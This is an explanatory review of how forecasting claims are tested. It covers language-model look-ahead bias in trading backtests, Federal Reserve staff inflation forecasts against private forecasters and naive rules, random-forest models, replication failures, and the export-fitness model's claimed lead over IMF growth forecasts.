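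Evidence is mixed on how much the models' memory of past prices matters. Roy and colleagues cite a benchmark by Benhenda in which DeepSeek's returns fell by about 22 percentage points once the test moved past the end of its training data. They also cite He and colleagues, who trained models only on text from before each forecast date. Those models predicted next-day returns about as profitably as a much larger conventional model, so He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting.

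Roy and colleagues published a paper in March 2026 and withdrew its main result in a second version later that year. They had built a filter to remove trading signals that a language model had memorised, and they first reported that it produced a Sharpe ratio of 4.11, a 49% improvement. Peer review prompted them to audit their work, and they found that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. They had also treated 93 test dates, about 21 days apart, as consecutive trading days, which alone multiplied every Sharpe ratio by about 4.5, enough to turn 0.9 into 4.1. The filter was also faulty, removing nothing in 57% of cases.

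The second version of the paper extended the test to 277 dates, with seven language models and 50 large US companies. The filter did not improve risk-adjusted returns after costs in any form, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any form of the filter. The paper calculates that the test would need about 862 informative trading days, roughly three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

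## US inflation: the Federal Reserve staff, simple rules and machine learning

The longest-running comparison between models and an institutional forecaster concerns US inflation. Since the 1990s, economists have tested the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts against those of private forecasters, equations that predict inflation from unemployment, a one-line rule and data-rich statistical methods. The most accurate method has changed with the years tested, so much of the debate is about which years to include.

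### The staff's early lead

Christina and David Romer made the strongest case for the staff in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996). They compared the staff's Greenbook forecasts up to December 1991 with forecasts from three private sources. These were Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly consensus of about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms; Data Resources, Inc., a commercial forecasting company; and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The target was the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces.

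The Romers did not ask who had the lower MSE. They asked whether a private forecaster would have gained from seeing the staff's number, and for that they ran a regression:

$$\pi - P = \alpha + \beta\,(S - P) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is actual inflation, $P$ is the private forecast, $S$ is the staff's forecast, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained part. Leaving the constant aside, the best forecast combining the two is $(1-\beta)P + \beta S$, so $\beta$ is the weight the staff's forecast should get. If the private forecast is 4% and the staff's is 3%, the best forecast is 4% when $\beta$ is 0, 3.5% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 3% when $\beta$ is 1, in which case the private forecast adds nothing.

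For quarters beyond the current one, the Romers' estimates of $\beta$, the weight on the staff forecast, mostly fell between 1 and 1.5, and almost all were significant at the 1% level. The estimates stayed around 1 when they dropped October 1979 to December 1984, a period when the staff had foreseen a sharp fall in inflation that private forecasters missed. They also put the staff at a disadvantage by using its forecast from the month before the private one, which barely changed the estimates. When they included all three private forecasts at once, the weight on the staff forecast was about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to 1 further out, though the staff forecast added essentially nothing for the current quarter. The published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), kept the conclusion that the Fed knew a good deal about inflation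 that commercial forecasters did not.

Whether the Federal Reserve staff's lead should last depends partly on its cause. The Romers credited the staff's size and skill. They thought inside knowledge of where interest rates were going was an unlikely explanation, because monetary policy takes at least three or four quarters to have much effect on inflation and the staff's forecasts were already useful one or two quarters ahead.

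### The Atkeson-Ohanian rule

The standard tool for forecasting inflation was the Phillips curve, an equation in which inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low and fall when it is high. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared forecasts from such equations with the simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Over the previous 15 years, none of the Phillips-curve forecasts was more accurate than this rule, and they predicted the direction of change in inflation no better than a coin flip.

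Stock and Watson report in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* that the test covered 1984 to 1999 and 264 specifications, which combined three inflation measures, two indicators of economic activity and various numbers of past quarters. The root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of the Phillips curves ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive rule, or 0.98 to 3.76 times in MSE terms. Even the best specification reduced the MSE by only 2%, so the evidence against the Phillips curve is strong for those 16 years. The staff's Greenbook forecasts were also less accurate than the naive rule over the same period.

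Atkeson and Ohanian's result was surprising partly because they used a harder benchmark. Earlier studies had mostly compared Phillips curves with an autoregression, an equation that predicts inflation from its own past values. Stock and Watson show that over 1984–1999 the Phillips curve based on unemployment did about as well as the autoregression, while the new naive rule did much better than either. The result therefore reflected the harder benchmark as much as a flaw in the models.

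### Choosing the years and the horizon

A naive rule's success can also depend on the test period. Stock and Watson reviewed the papers that followed Atkeson and Ohanian's and found that the original result depends "rather delicately" on the sample and the horizon. Christopher Sims compared the staff's Greenbook forecasts with the naive rule and found that the staff were more accurate over 1979–1995 but not over 1984–1995. The years 1979 to 1983 include the peak and collapse of high inflation, when assuming that next year will look like last year produces large errors.

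The same thing happened to the Phillips curve. In an earlier study, Stock and Watson found that a forecast based on unemployment had 0.89 times the RMSE of an autoregression in 1970–1983 and 1.01 times in 1984–1996. Its MSE was therefore about 21% lower than the autoregression's in the first period and slightly higher in the second. Jonas Fisher and colleagues found that Phillips curves beat the naive rule in 1977–1984, and again for one inflation measure in 1993–2000. In Stephen Cecchetti's tests, Phillips curves did well on average over both 1977–1994 and 1987–1994, but Stock and Watson point out that the result for the shorter period owes much to the 1990 recession.

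The forecast horizon also matters. Atkeson and Ohanian tested only forecasts of the next four quarters, and Stock and Watson later found that the rule's lead over other forecasts based on past inflation was specific to that horizon and to 1984–1999. They proposed a more robust benchmark, which splits inflation into a slowly moving trend and temporary noise and lets the size of each vary over time. Tests against that benchmark supported Atkeson and Ohanian's broader point that, since about 1985, Phillips curves have not on average beaten forecasts that use only past inflation.

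Hindsight can easily enter even the simplest forecasting rule. Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon found that forecasting 2.0% every time beat both the naive rule and an autoregression at predicting one measure of US core inflation (inflation without food and energy) two years ahead from 1995 to 2007. But the United States had no official inflation target in those years, and Diron and Mojon chose 2.0% after seeing the data. The same rule would have performed very badly in the 1970s.

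It is hard to tell how much of this instability is real, because there is so little independent evidence. Stock and Watson note that 1990 to 2003 contains only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter periods. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken simulated what chance alone would produce and concluded that much of the Phillips curve's poor performance could be a statistical artefact. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan used a formal test for a single reversal and found that the curve's predictive ability fell sharply after 1984. Stock and Watson did not resolve the disagreement.

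Stock and Watson also ran their own comparison, with 192 forecasting procedures, five inflation measures and quarterly data from 1953 to early 2008. Phillips curves improved forecasts in some episodes and worsened them in others. If unemployment were about to jump by two percentage points, the average results would imply ignoring the news, but they suspect that a practising forecaster would still lower the inflation forecast, and think this might be right. Average accuracy over calm decades is weak evidence about the few quarters in which the extra variable matters.

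The general view of Phillips curves has not changed much since. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) lists several studies in which Phillips curve forecasts are little or no better than forecasts based on past inflation alone.

### The staff's lead after 1991

The Romers' data stopped in 1991. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) added the next ten years and compared the staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the same kind of naive rule. The table gives each forecaster's relative MSE for inflation in a single quarter. A value below 1 means the forecasts were more accurate than the rule's.

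| Quarters ahead | Staff, 1974–1991 | Survey, 1974–1991 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Survey, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.18 |

In the first period, the staff and the survey both beat the naive rule easily. In the second, the survey was less accurate than the rule at every horizon except the current quarter, and the staff's lead over the rule was no longer significant at the 5% level at any horizon. Inflation had become calmer, which reduced the rule's MSE four quarters ahead from 6.51 to 0.93 but also left less movement that experts could predict.

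D'Agostino and Whelan then repeated the Romers' main test, giving each forecast its own weight. Four quarters ahead, the weight on the staff's forecast fell from 1.57, which was highly significant, to 0.28, which was not. They also re-ran the test on every ten-year window in the data and found that the staff's year-ahead advantage eroded steadily from the early 1990s, while its current-quarter advantage persisted.

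But their table also supports a more favorable view of the staff's record. Multiplying the ratios by the naive rule's MSE gives the staff an MSE of about 0.71 four quarters ahead in 1992–2001, against 1.10 for the survey. The staff's MSE was therefore 36% lower than the survey's, compared with 39% lower in the earlier period, so its proportional lead hardly shrank. The regression and the MSE may give different results because the regression's constant absorbs any steady tendency to forecast too high or too low, while the MSE counts it as error. A survey that kept overestimating inflation through the 1990s would look bad by MSE and much better in the regression. Both tests use 40 quarters of data.

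If the Fed's year-ahead lead did fade, the Romers' explanation does not easily account for it, because the Fed still had its large staff. D'Agostino and Whelan (Whelan had worked on the Fed's price forecasts) think that inside knowledge mattered more than the Romers allowed. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing its interest-rate decisions, and by then its commitment to low inflation was clearer to outsiders, so private forecasters could work out how much inflation the Fed would tolerate. A large staff still helps with the current quarter, where the work is adding up detailed price data.

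Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested the staff's forecasts against stronger statistical methods in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts Using a Large Real-Time Dataset* (2009), using a large set of economic variables as they stood at the time of each Greenbook since 1979. For inflation, the best methods that used many variables beat those that used only past inflation, and the Greenbook beat them all. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, summarise the work as placing the staff close to the best achievable, with a smaller and more variable lead than the Romers found.

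### Near parity over forty years

Chudik and Martínez García of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the longest comparison in May 2026. They matched each of 318 staff forecasts from July 1980 to December 2019 with the Blue Chip consensus of the same month. The forecasts were for consumer price index inflation over the next four quarters. They define an error as actual inflation minus the forecast, so a positive error means inflation was higher than forecast.

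| | MSE | 5th percentile of errors | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.63 | −2.63 | −1.84 | 1.61 | 2.17 |
| Blue Chip | 1.58 | −2.61 | −2.04 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Average of the two | 1.54 | −2.51 | −1.93 | 1.32 | 1.87 |

The staff's MSE was 3% higher than that of Blue Chip's private forecasters, which is close to a tie. Blue Chip often came out a few days earlier in the month, so the staff may have had the advantage of slightly more data.

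The large misses differ more than the averages do. In one forecast out of twenty, inflation exceeded the staff's forecast by more than 2.17 points, compared with 1.60 for Blue Chip. A reader worried mainly about unexpectedly high inflation would have preferred Blue Chip. When inflation was unexpectedly low, the staff's errors were smaller than Blue Chip's at the 10th percentile and about the same at the 5th. The "downside" edge in the article's title is therefore thin, since it appears at only one of the two percentiles.

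These figures aren't enough to establish which forecaster is better. The MSEs imply a correlation of about 0.92 between the two sets of errors. At that correlation, detecting a 3% difference reliably would take roughly 5,000 independent forecasts, according to the sample-size formula from the first section. There are only 318 forecasts, and they overlap heavily because a new one appeared about every six weeks and each covered the year ahead. The whole period contains only 39 non-overlapping four-quarter outcomes.

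### Testing for a change of leader

Chudik and Martínez García also computed the MSEs over a moving window of the latest 100 forecasts. The staff did better early in the sample. From the early 2000s, when the staff worried about deflation that did not arrive, Blue Chip generally had the lower MSE. Each window covers about twelve years, so one that ends in 2003 starts around 1990, and the change may have begun well before it showed up in these MSEs.

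Looking along a moving average for the moment when the lead changed carries the same danger as picking the best of many trading rules. There are 219 windows of 100 in a series of 318, and the most striking one is likely to pass an ordinary test by luck. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed a correction, which they call the fluctuation test, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010). It works as follows:

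1. Compute the loss differential for every forecast, as in a Diebold-Mariano test.
2. Slide a window along the series, and in each position divide the average differential by its standard error.
3. Take the largest of these statistics, ignoring the sign.
4. Compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. The value depends on how long the window is relative to the whole sample.

For a window of 100 in a sample of 318, the 5% critical value is about 3.0 instead of 1.96. Chudik and Martínez García report no such test for their reversal. They do cite Lukas Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan, who re-examined the Romers' evidence, allowing for changes over time, and found that the Fed's information advantage had weakened in recent years. A reversal that appears in several studies with different inflation measures and private forecasters is more believable than one that appears in a single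 chart, although all the studies draw on the same few decades of US history.

The fluctuation test can show that one forecaster led at some point, but neither it nor a full-sample average guarantees anything about the next ten years. In the Dallas comparison, a sample running from 1980 to the mid-1990s would have shown the Fed staff ahead, while one starting in 2003 would have shown Blue Chip ahead.

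### Why the average beat both

The lowest MSE in the Dallas table belongs to neither forecaster. Averaging the two gave 1.54, and the reason is a piece of algebra that holds for any pair of forecasts:

$$\text{MSE of the average} = \frac{\text{MSE}_S + \text{MSE}_P}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\,\overline{(S-P)^2}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their MSEs minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. If the staff forecasts 3%, Blue Chip forecasts 2% and inflation turns out to be 4%, the squared errors are 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. The average forecast, 2.5%, has a squared error of 2.25, which is lower by a quarter of the squared one-point gap. In the Dallas data, the mean of the two MSEs is 1.605 and the average forecast's MSE is 1.54. The mean squared gap was therefore about 0.26, so the two forecasters typically disagreed by about half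 a point.

The MSE of an average of two forecasts is never higher than the mean of their MSEs. The average beats the better forecast only if the difference between their MSEs is small relative to how much the forecasts disagree. Here the MSEs were 0.05 apart, so the better one was 0.025 below their mean. The average's MSE was 0.065 below that mean, so it beat the better forecast by 0.04.

Unequal weights would not have helped. If we ignore any steady bias, the Dallas figures imply a best weight of about 0.4 on the staff and 0.6 on Blue Chip, and the MSE of that mixture rounds to 1.54, the same as with equal weights. The Romers estimated the weight on the staff at around 1, using data to 1991 and a different price index. Stock and Watson describe a study by Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei in which combined inflation forecasts did not systematically improve on individual ones.

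A new model can add information to the staff's forecast without beating it. A model with a somewhat higher MSE than the staff's can still be worth including in an average if its errors are different enough from the staff's.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

The Dallas comparison ends just before the staff's worst recent failure. *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff’s Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025), written by Fed economists, reviews that failure. In March 2021 the staff expected core inflation of 2.2% for the year, measured by the index of personal consumption expenditures. Actual inflation was 4.6%. The staff raised its 2021 forecast to 3.1% in July and 4.0% in October, each time expecting the causes to fade. Its forecast for 2022 was 2.8% in January of that year and 3.8% in March.

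Most of the miss did not come from bad forecasts of the usual drivers. When Peneva and colleagues put the actual paths of unemployment, import prices and energy prices into a Phillips curve estimated on pre-pandemic data, it predicted only a small part of the surge. The staff did warn of upside risk, but its high-inflation scenario of March 2021 had total inflation at 2.4% by the end of 2022, and the actual figure was 6%.

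The Atkeson-Ohanian rule did no better over those two years. Core inflation in 2020 was 1.4%, so at the start of 2021 the rule forecast 1.4% and missed by 3.2 points, while the staff's March forecast missed by 2.4. A year later the rule forecast 4.6%. Core inflation in 2022 was close to 5%, so the rule was nearly right and the staff's January forecast was more than 2 points too low. The two sums of squared errors are about equal, but a test of only one year would have favoured the staff in 2021 and the rule in 2022.

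Other forecasts failed as well. The Chicago Fed compared forecasts by households, professional forecasters and the Fed's policymakers, and found that average errors were about three times larger in 2020–2024 than before the pandemic. The Fed publishes its policymakers' forecasts promptly, but they are separate from the staff's, so a model that beats the policymakers has not necessarily beaten the staff. Steil argues in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that the policymakers' forecasts are consistently less accurate than private ones and simply converge on the Fed's target beyond a year.

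### Random forests

By 2020 the usual advice was that forecasts based on past inflation alone were nearly impossible to beat. Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues disputed this in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), which became the standard citation for machine learning in inflation forecasting. They used more than 100 monthly US economic series from 1960 onwards, re-estimated each model on a rolling window, and forecast inflation one to twelve months ahead over 1990–2015. The benchmarks were the last observed value, an autoregression, and Stock and Watson's model of trend and noise.

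The random forest performed best. A single decision tree splits past months into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment rose or oil prices fell, and forecasts the average inflation that followed in the matching group. One tree overfits badly. A random forest grows hundreds of them, each on a random resample of the past and with only a random subset of the variables available at each split, and averages their forecasts. Medeiros and colleagues reported that it cut MSE by up to 30% relative to the univariate benchmarks. They credited both how it selects variables and its ability to capture nonlinear relationships.

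This is better evidence than most claims of its kind have. The test period is long, the benchmarks include a strong one, and other economists have replicated the main results. Andrea Naghi, Eoghan O'Neill and Martina Danielova Zaharieva did so in *The Benefits of Forecasting Inflation with Machine Learning* (2024), then added many more machine-learning methods to the comparison. Replication rules out a coding error or an irreproducible result, but it can't remove the hindsight in a backtest, because the replicators know the same history.

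A Czech National Bank study shows how the choice among versions of a random forest affects the reported gain. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) trained a forest to estimate the whole range of possible outcomes and tried five ways of turning that range into a single forecast. They kept the one with the lowest errors over the test period, a weighted mixture of five points in the range, and compared it with other models over the same period. The table shows the MSE of two versions relative to an autoregression, calculated from the published errors.

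| Months ahead | Forest, median of the range | Forest, best of the five versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The median is the usual choice, and an earlier paper on the euro area used it. The median lost to the autoregression at three months and tied with it at nine. The best version won at every horizon, by 11% to 25%, but part of that lead comes from choosing it with the same data used to evaluate it. Blaha and colleagues had a reason to expect the weighted version to do better, since it can shift towards higher outcomes when inflation is rising. The gain is therefore probably not all luck, but only a test on later data can show how much of it is.

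Forests also have a built-in weakness that 2021 exposed. Since each tree forecasts an average of past outcomes, the forest can't predict a value beyond any it has seen. From 2021 to 2023 Czech inflation rose above the top of the range that the model considered 90% likely, six months ahead. Blaha and colleagues expect their model to cope better now that it has been through one surge. They compared it with time-series and linear models and did not set it against the bank's own inflation forecast. (The bank has run a direct contest for GDP, which a later section covers.)

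### What an independent re-computation can turn up

Machine-learning studies are hard to replicate. *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)*, from macroforecast, documents one attempt in detail. The original study, by Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, used ten monthly US series from 1980 to 2017 to test ways of preparing economic data for machine learning. For each series and horizon, it compared 80 combinations of five machine-learning methods and sixteen sets of predictors. The main text shows only the best combination for each series and horizon, and an appendix gives the full figures.

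The developers of macroforecast, a forecasting package, rebuilt the whole exercise in their own code. Their ratios matched the published ones to within about 0.02 one month ahead, but the gap widened with the horizon. They traced the gap to bugs in their own software and found no error in the published study.

The worst bug was in the benchmark, a standard model that summarises many series in a few common factors. The faulty version used stale data, and its RMSE for unemployment two years ahead was 49% too high. A competing model only as accurate as the correct benchmark would have had a relative RMSE of 0.67, and so would have appeared to cut MSE by more than half. Once the developers had fixed the bugs, the benchmark's error came within about 2% of the published figure. A second bug shortened the test period. One group of predictors included a series that began only in 1992, and the program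 scored every model on 1992–2017 instead of 1980–2017 without warning.

They also found a case in which the result flipped even though no forecast was wrong. One method of forecasting housing starts two years ahead had an RMSE 11% lower than one version of the benchmark and 57% higher than another. The published study had used the second version.

Across the ten series and six horizons, the corrected benchmark errors still differed from the published ones by a median of 11%. The developers attribute this mainly to differences between software libraries. Many published gains are no larger than 11%. For consumer prices one month ahead, the random-forest ratios that macroforecast reproduces from the appendix for four sets of predictors are 1.00, 1.00, 0.97 and 1.01, so the random forest gained almost nothing over the factor benchmark.

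Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce the main results of 67 macroeconomics papers from 13 respected journals, using the original data and code (*Is Economics Research Replicable?*, 2015). They reproduced 22 without help. After excluding eight papers that used confidential data or software they did not have, and asking the remaining researchers for help, they reproduced 29 of 59. Their sample was not specific to forecasting, and failing to reproduce a result doesn't show that it is false. But an auditor who has only the published paper should not assume that the numbers will come out the same.

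### Beating a rule and beating the staff

Most machine-learning papers on inflation measure their gains against a statistical rule. Whether such a gain would also beat an institution depends on how far the institution was ahead of the rule. The largest gain that Medeiros and colleagues reported was a 30% cut in the naive rule's MSE, or a relative MSE of 0.70. In D'Agostino and Whelan's figures for inflation four quarters ahead, the Federal Reserve staff's relative MSE was 0.38 in 1974–1991 and 0.76 in 1992–2001. A model at 0.70 would have had an MSE almost twice the staff's in the first period and slightly below it in the second. This comparison is only illustrative, because the two studies forecast different measures of inflation over different horizons.

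Faust and Wright are among the few to have compared simple rules, data-rich methods and the Fed staff's forecasts in one test, using only the data available when each forecast was made. The data-rich methods beat the simple rules but not the staff. They worked before random forests became popular, so a newer method might do better in the same test. The Fed withholds the staff's forecasts for at least five years, so the newest complete set available in late 2026 is from 2020. For later periods, modellers have to use private forecasts such as Blue Chip or the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the benchmark in the language-model studies discussed in a later section. On the Dallas figures, the Blue Chip consensus is about as hard to beat as the staff.

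## Growth models said to beat the International Monetary Fund

The Federal Reserve staff forecast a single economy, so any test against them has few independent outcomes. The IMF forecasts growth in nearly every country, which seems to offer far more evidence. Its *World Economic Outlook*, published every April and October, covers the current year and the next five. In 2018 three physicists in Rome, Andrea Tacchella, Dario Mazzilli and Luciano Pietronero, reported in *Nature Physics* that a two-variable model had beaten the IMF's five-year growth forecasts by more than 25%. Yirka (2018), in *Using physics to make better GDP estimates*, described the claim for general readers, and the World Bank now publishes the model's main variable among its indicators.

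### How the model measures fitness

The two variables are GDP per person and "fitness", which measures how many products a country exports competitively and how hard those products are to make. The fitness calculation starts from a table of countries and products. A country scores 1 for a product that makes up at least as large a share of the country's exports as of world exports, and 0 otherwise. If cars make up 8% of world exports and 12% of a country's exports, the country scores 1 for cars.

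The algorithm then estimates the fitness of countries and the complexity of products together. Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity*, give the two equations:

$$F_c^{(n)} = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p^{(n-1)}, \qquad Q_p^{(n)} = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}\,/\,F_c^{(n-1)}}$$

Here $M_{cp}$ is the 0 or 1 in the table, $F_c$ is the fitness of country $c$, $Q_p$ is the complexity of product $p$, and $n$ counts the rounds. All fitness and complexity values start at 1. After each round the algorithm divides each set of values by its average, and it repeats until the numbers settle.

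Suppose country A exports wheat, cars and chips, B exports wheat and cars, and C exports only wheat. After one round their fitness is 3, 2 and 1, or 1.5, 1 and 0.5 after dividing by the average. Wheat has a complexity of 1/3 and chips have a complexity of 1, so chips are three times as complex. In the second round, wheat's complexity is 1/(1/1.5 + 1/1 + 1/0.5), or 0.27, and chips' is 1.5, so chips are now 5.5 times as complex. Wheat's relative complexity drops because C, the country with the lowest fitness, can export it.

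The reciprocal in the fitness formula keeps oil from being rated as sophisticated just because Norway and the United States export it. In the 2015 fitness ranking, China comes first and Qatar 118th. A rival index, which uses simple averages, put Qatar 31st and China 42nd. Pietronero and colleagues see this as strong support for fitness, but a sensible ranking is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

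### From similar countries to a forecast

The model forecasts a country's growth from what happened to similar countries in the past. It places each country in each year on a chart of fitness against GDP per person. To forecast from 2010, it finds earlier cases near the same point and measures how far they moved over the following five years. Pietronero and colleagues divided the chart into squares and averaged the movements that began in each one. Countries with high fitness had mostly moved in the same direction, while those with low fitness had scattered, so the spread of past movements also indicates how far to trust a forecast.

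A later version replaces the squares with weights that shrink with distance. Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth*, explain that the original procedure draws 1,000 random sets of past cases, favouring the nearest, and averages each set. With enough draws, the result matches a weighted average of past growth. If three neighbours grew by 5%, 4% and 1% a year and have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the forecast is 7.1/1.6, or about 4.4%.

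A further variant mixes in the country's own recent growth, because growth tends to persist:

$$\hat g = \frac{g_a/\sigma_a + g_r/\sigma_r}{1/\sigma_a + 1/\sigma_r}$$

where $g_a$ is the forecast from similar countries, $\sigma_a$ its uncertainty, $g_r$ the country's recent growth and $\sigma_r$ how much its growth has varied. If similar countries imply 4% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and the country has been growing at 7% with a variability of 2 points, the combined forecast is 5%.

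### How large the gain was

The reported gain varies widely between papers. *On the predictability of growth*, a 2017 World Bank working paper by Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues, compared an earlier version of the model with the IMF's forecasts, and Pietronero and colleagues published the resulting table. *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with fitness as one of two methods. Errors below are in percentage points of growth a year.

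| Comparison | Average absolute error: model | IMF | Gain | RMSE: model | IMF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietronero and colleagues, similar countries only | 2.01 | 2.03 | 1% | 2.64 | 3.05 | 13% |
| Pietronero and colleagues, with recent growth | 1.97 | 2.03 | 3% | 2.60 | 3.05 | 15% |
| Ye and colleagues, fitness | 2.17 | 3.22 | 33% | 2.80 | 3.75 | 25% |

The model's errors are slightly higher in the later test than in the earlier one. Its advantage over the IMF grew because the IMF's average absolute error rose by 59%. The two tests cover different countries and years, so some change is natural, but an auditor should ask why the IMF's error rose so much.

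One possible reason is a mismatch of units. Ye and colleagues measure actual growth in constant 2017 dollars, which exclude inflation. The IMF forecasts they use for Sweden are 4.1% a year for 2009–14 and 4.4% for 2010–15, very high for real growth per person in a rich country. Actual growth was 1.6% and 1.3%. If the forecasts came from a series in current dollars, they would include roughly 2 points a year of expected inflation. Removing it would cut the IMF's errors on Sweden from 2.5 and 3.1 points to 0.5 and 1.1. Ye and colleagues do not name the IMF series they used, so this is only a suspicion. The *Nature Physics* comparison is worth checking for the same problem, since Ye and colleagues follow its method.

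The re-test is also only partly independent. Ye and colleagues used the Rome group's forecasting method and fitness data, and they thank Pietronero and two colleagues for the patent data. They say they kept only countries with forecasts from all three methods in all three periods, which left 223 cases. Since 223 isn't divisible by three, at least one country must have had an incomplete set.

The 2017 table probably scored the model and the IMF on different cases, because its margins of error are about as wide as they would be if the model had made some 2,600 independent forecasts and the IMF some 1,400. That difference alone could easily produce a gain of 1–3%.

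The Rome group has described its lead in several ways. The 2018 abstract puts it at "more than 25%". *Economic Complexity* (2019), a note by members of the group, calls the forecasts "competitive and slightly better" than the IMF's. Angelini and colleagues, who include Tacchella and Pietronero, report improvements of "up to 25%".

### Countries are not independent evidence

The *Nature Physics* test covered 169 countries but only three five-year windows, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). Ye and colleagues used 2008–13, 2009–14 and 2010–15, which give up to 507 forecasts. Neighbouring windows share four of their five years, and together the three span only seven years of growth, the equivalent of 1.4 separate windows. A model that won in all three would therefore have been tested on mostly the same years each time. Ye and colleagues report only the average over the three.

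Countries overlap too, because the same events hit many of them at once. If the loss differentials of any two countries have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ countries are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Average correlation between countries | Independent countries that 169 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 169 |
| 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |

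Adding countries can never raise the effective number of independent countries above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between countries. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand countries would provide less information than ten independent ones, so only more years of data would help.

The IMF's forecast errors are closely linked across countries. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared each country's errors with those for China. Five years ahead, the link was positive and statistically significant for close to 40% of economies. Where the link was positive, China's errors typically explained 40–50% of the variation in the other country's. Some of this cancels out when the IMF is compared with another model, since both may miss the same shock, but a bias that the IMF's forecasts share across countries does not. If the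 IMF was too optimistic about most of the world after 2008, a less optimistic model would beat it in most countries at once because of that single bias.

A fair test has to treat each year, not each country, as the unit of evidence. *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts* (2018), by the IMF economist Hellwig, groups errors by year when calculating their uncertainty. Hellwig points out that 40 years of data on 190 countries give 7,600 observations, but only 40 for anything that affects the whole world. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops versions of the Diebold-Mariano test for many countries and applies them to IMF and OECD growth forecasts for 29 countries over only 19 years.

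Detecting the improvement also takes a larger sample than readers might expect from the headline. A 25% cut in RMSE is a 44% cut in MSE. By the sample-size formula in the first section, detecting a cut of that size reliably takes about 40 independent forecasts if the standard deviation of the loss differential equals the benchmark's MSE. If the two forecasters' errors are normally distributed and, as the Rome group reports, uncorrelated, it takes about 108.

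### What the model knew

Ye and colleagues excluded patents issued after the forecast date from their measure. But their model starts from GDP per person for a full year, such as 2008, and statisticians finish that figure only in 2009 or later. Detailed export statistics also take time to appear. An IMF forecast issued during 2008 had to estimate both that year's output and its trade.

Data revisions add to the model's advantage. The later tests measure income in constant 2017 dollars, which did not exist in 2008. Angelini and colleagues, following the 2018 paper, also reconcile countries' conflicting trade reports and smooth each country's export table across years. If the smoothing uses all years at once, a country's 2008 entry depends partly on its later exports. A clean test would rebuild fitness from the trade data as they stood on each forecast date.

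The choice of which countries to include also matters. The fitness calculation failed to converge for 307 of Angelini and colleagues' country-years, about 8%, and they also dropped cases with very low fitness. They compared all their models on the same remaining cases, but the excluded countries are likely to be poor ones with few exports, for which a user might most want a forecast.

### How much fitness adds

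Angelini and colleagues provide the most useful test of the model's central idea because they compared versions with and without fitness. They forecast growth over one to nine years and scored the forecasts for periods ending in 2013 to 2017. Over two to four years, the most accurate version combined income, export fitness and a similar measure built from patents. From five years on, the version using income alone had the lowest average error.

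When Angelini and colleagues resampled the 406 forecasts, the average error of each version varied by more than the gap between any two versions. All the versions did much better than a naive rule that repeated each country's last growth rate, except when forecasting one year ahead. That rule is a weak benchmark over longer horizons, because unusually fast or slow growth tends not to last.

Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their preferred model replaced export fitness with a measure of how often other countries cite a country's patents, and its average absolute error was 2.04 points, compared with 2.17 for fitness. They chose this measure because it correlated well with income in data that ran to the end of the test period, so its small lead over fitness means little. But if a different variable does just as well, and no second variable is needed after five years, beating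 the IMF is poor evidence that export fitness drives growth. It may show only that a plain statistical average is hard to beat that far ahead.

### The IMF's record five years ahead

Hellwig compared IMF forecasts since 1990 with a simple benchmark that used the average growth rate of all countries from 1970 to the previous year as the forecast for every country and horizon. The IMF was much more accurate in the short run. Its advantage shrank as the horizon lengthened, and five years ahead the benchmark had a slightly lower mean squared error, though the difference wasn't significant.

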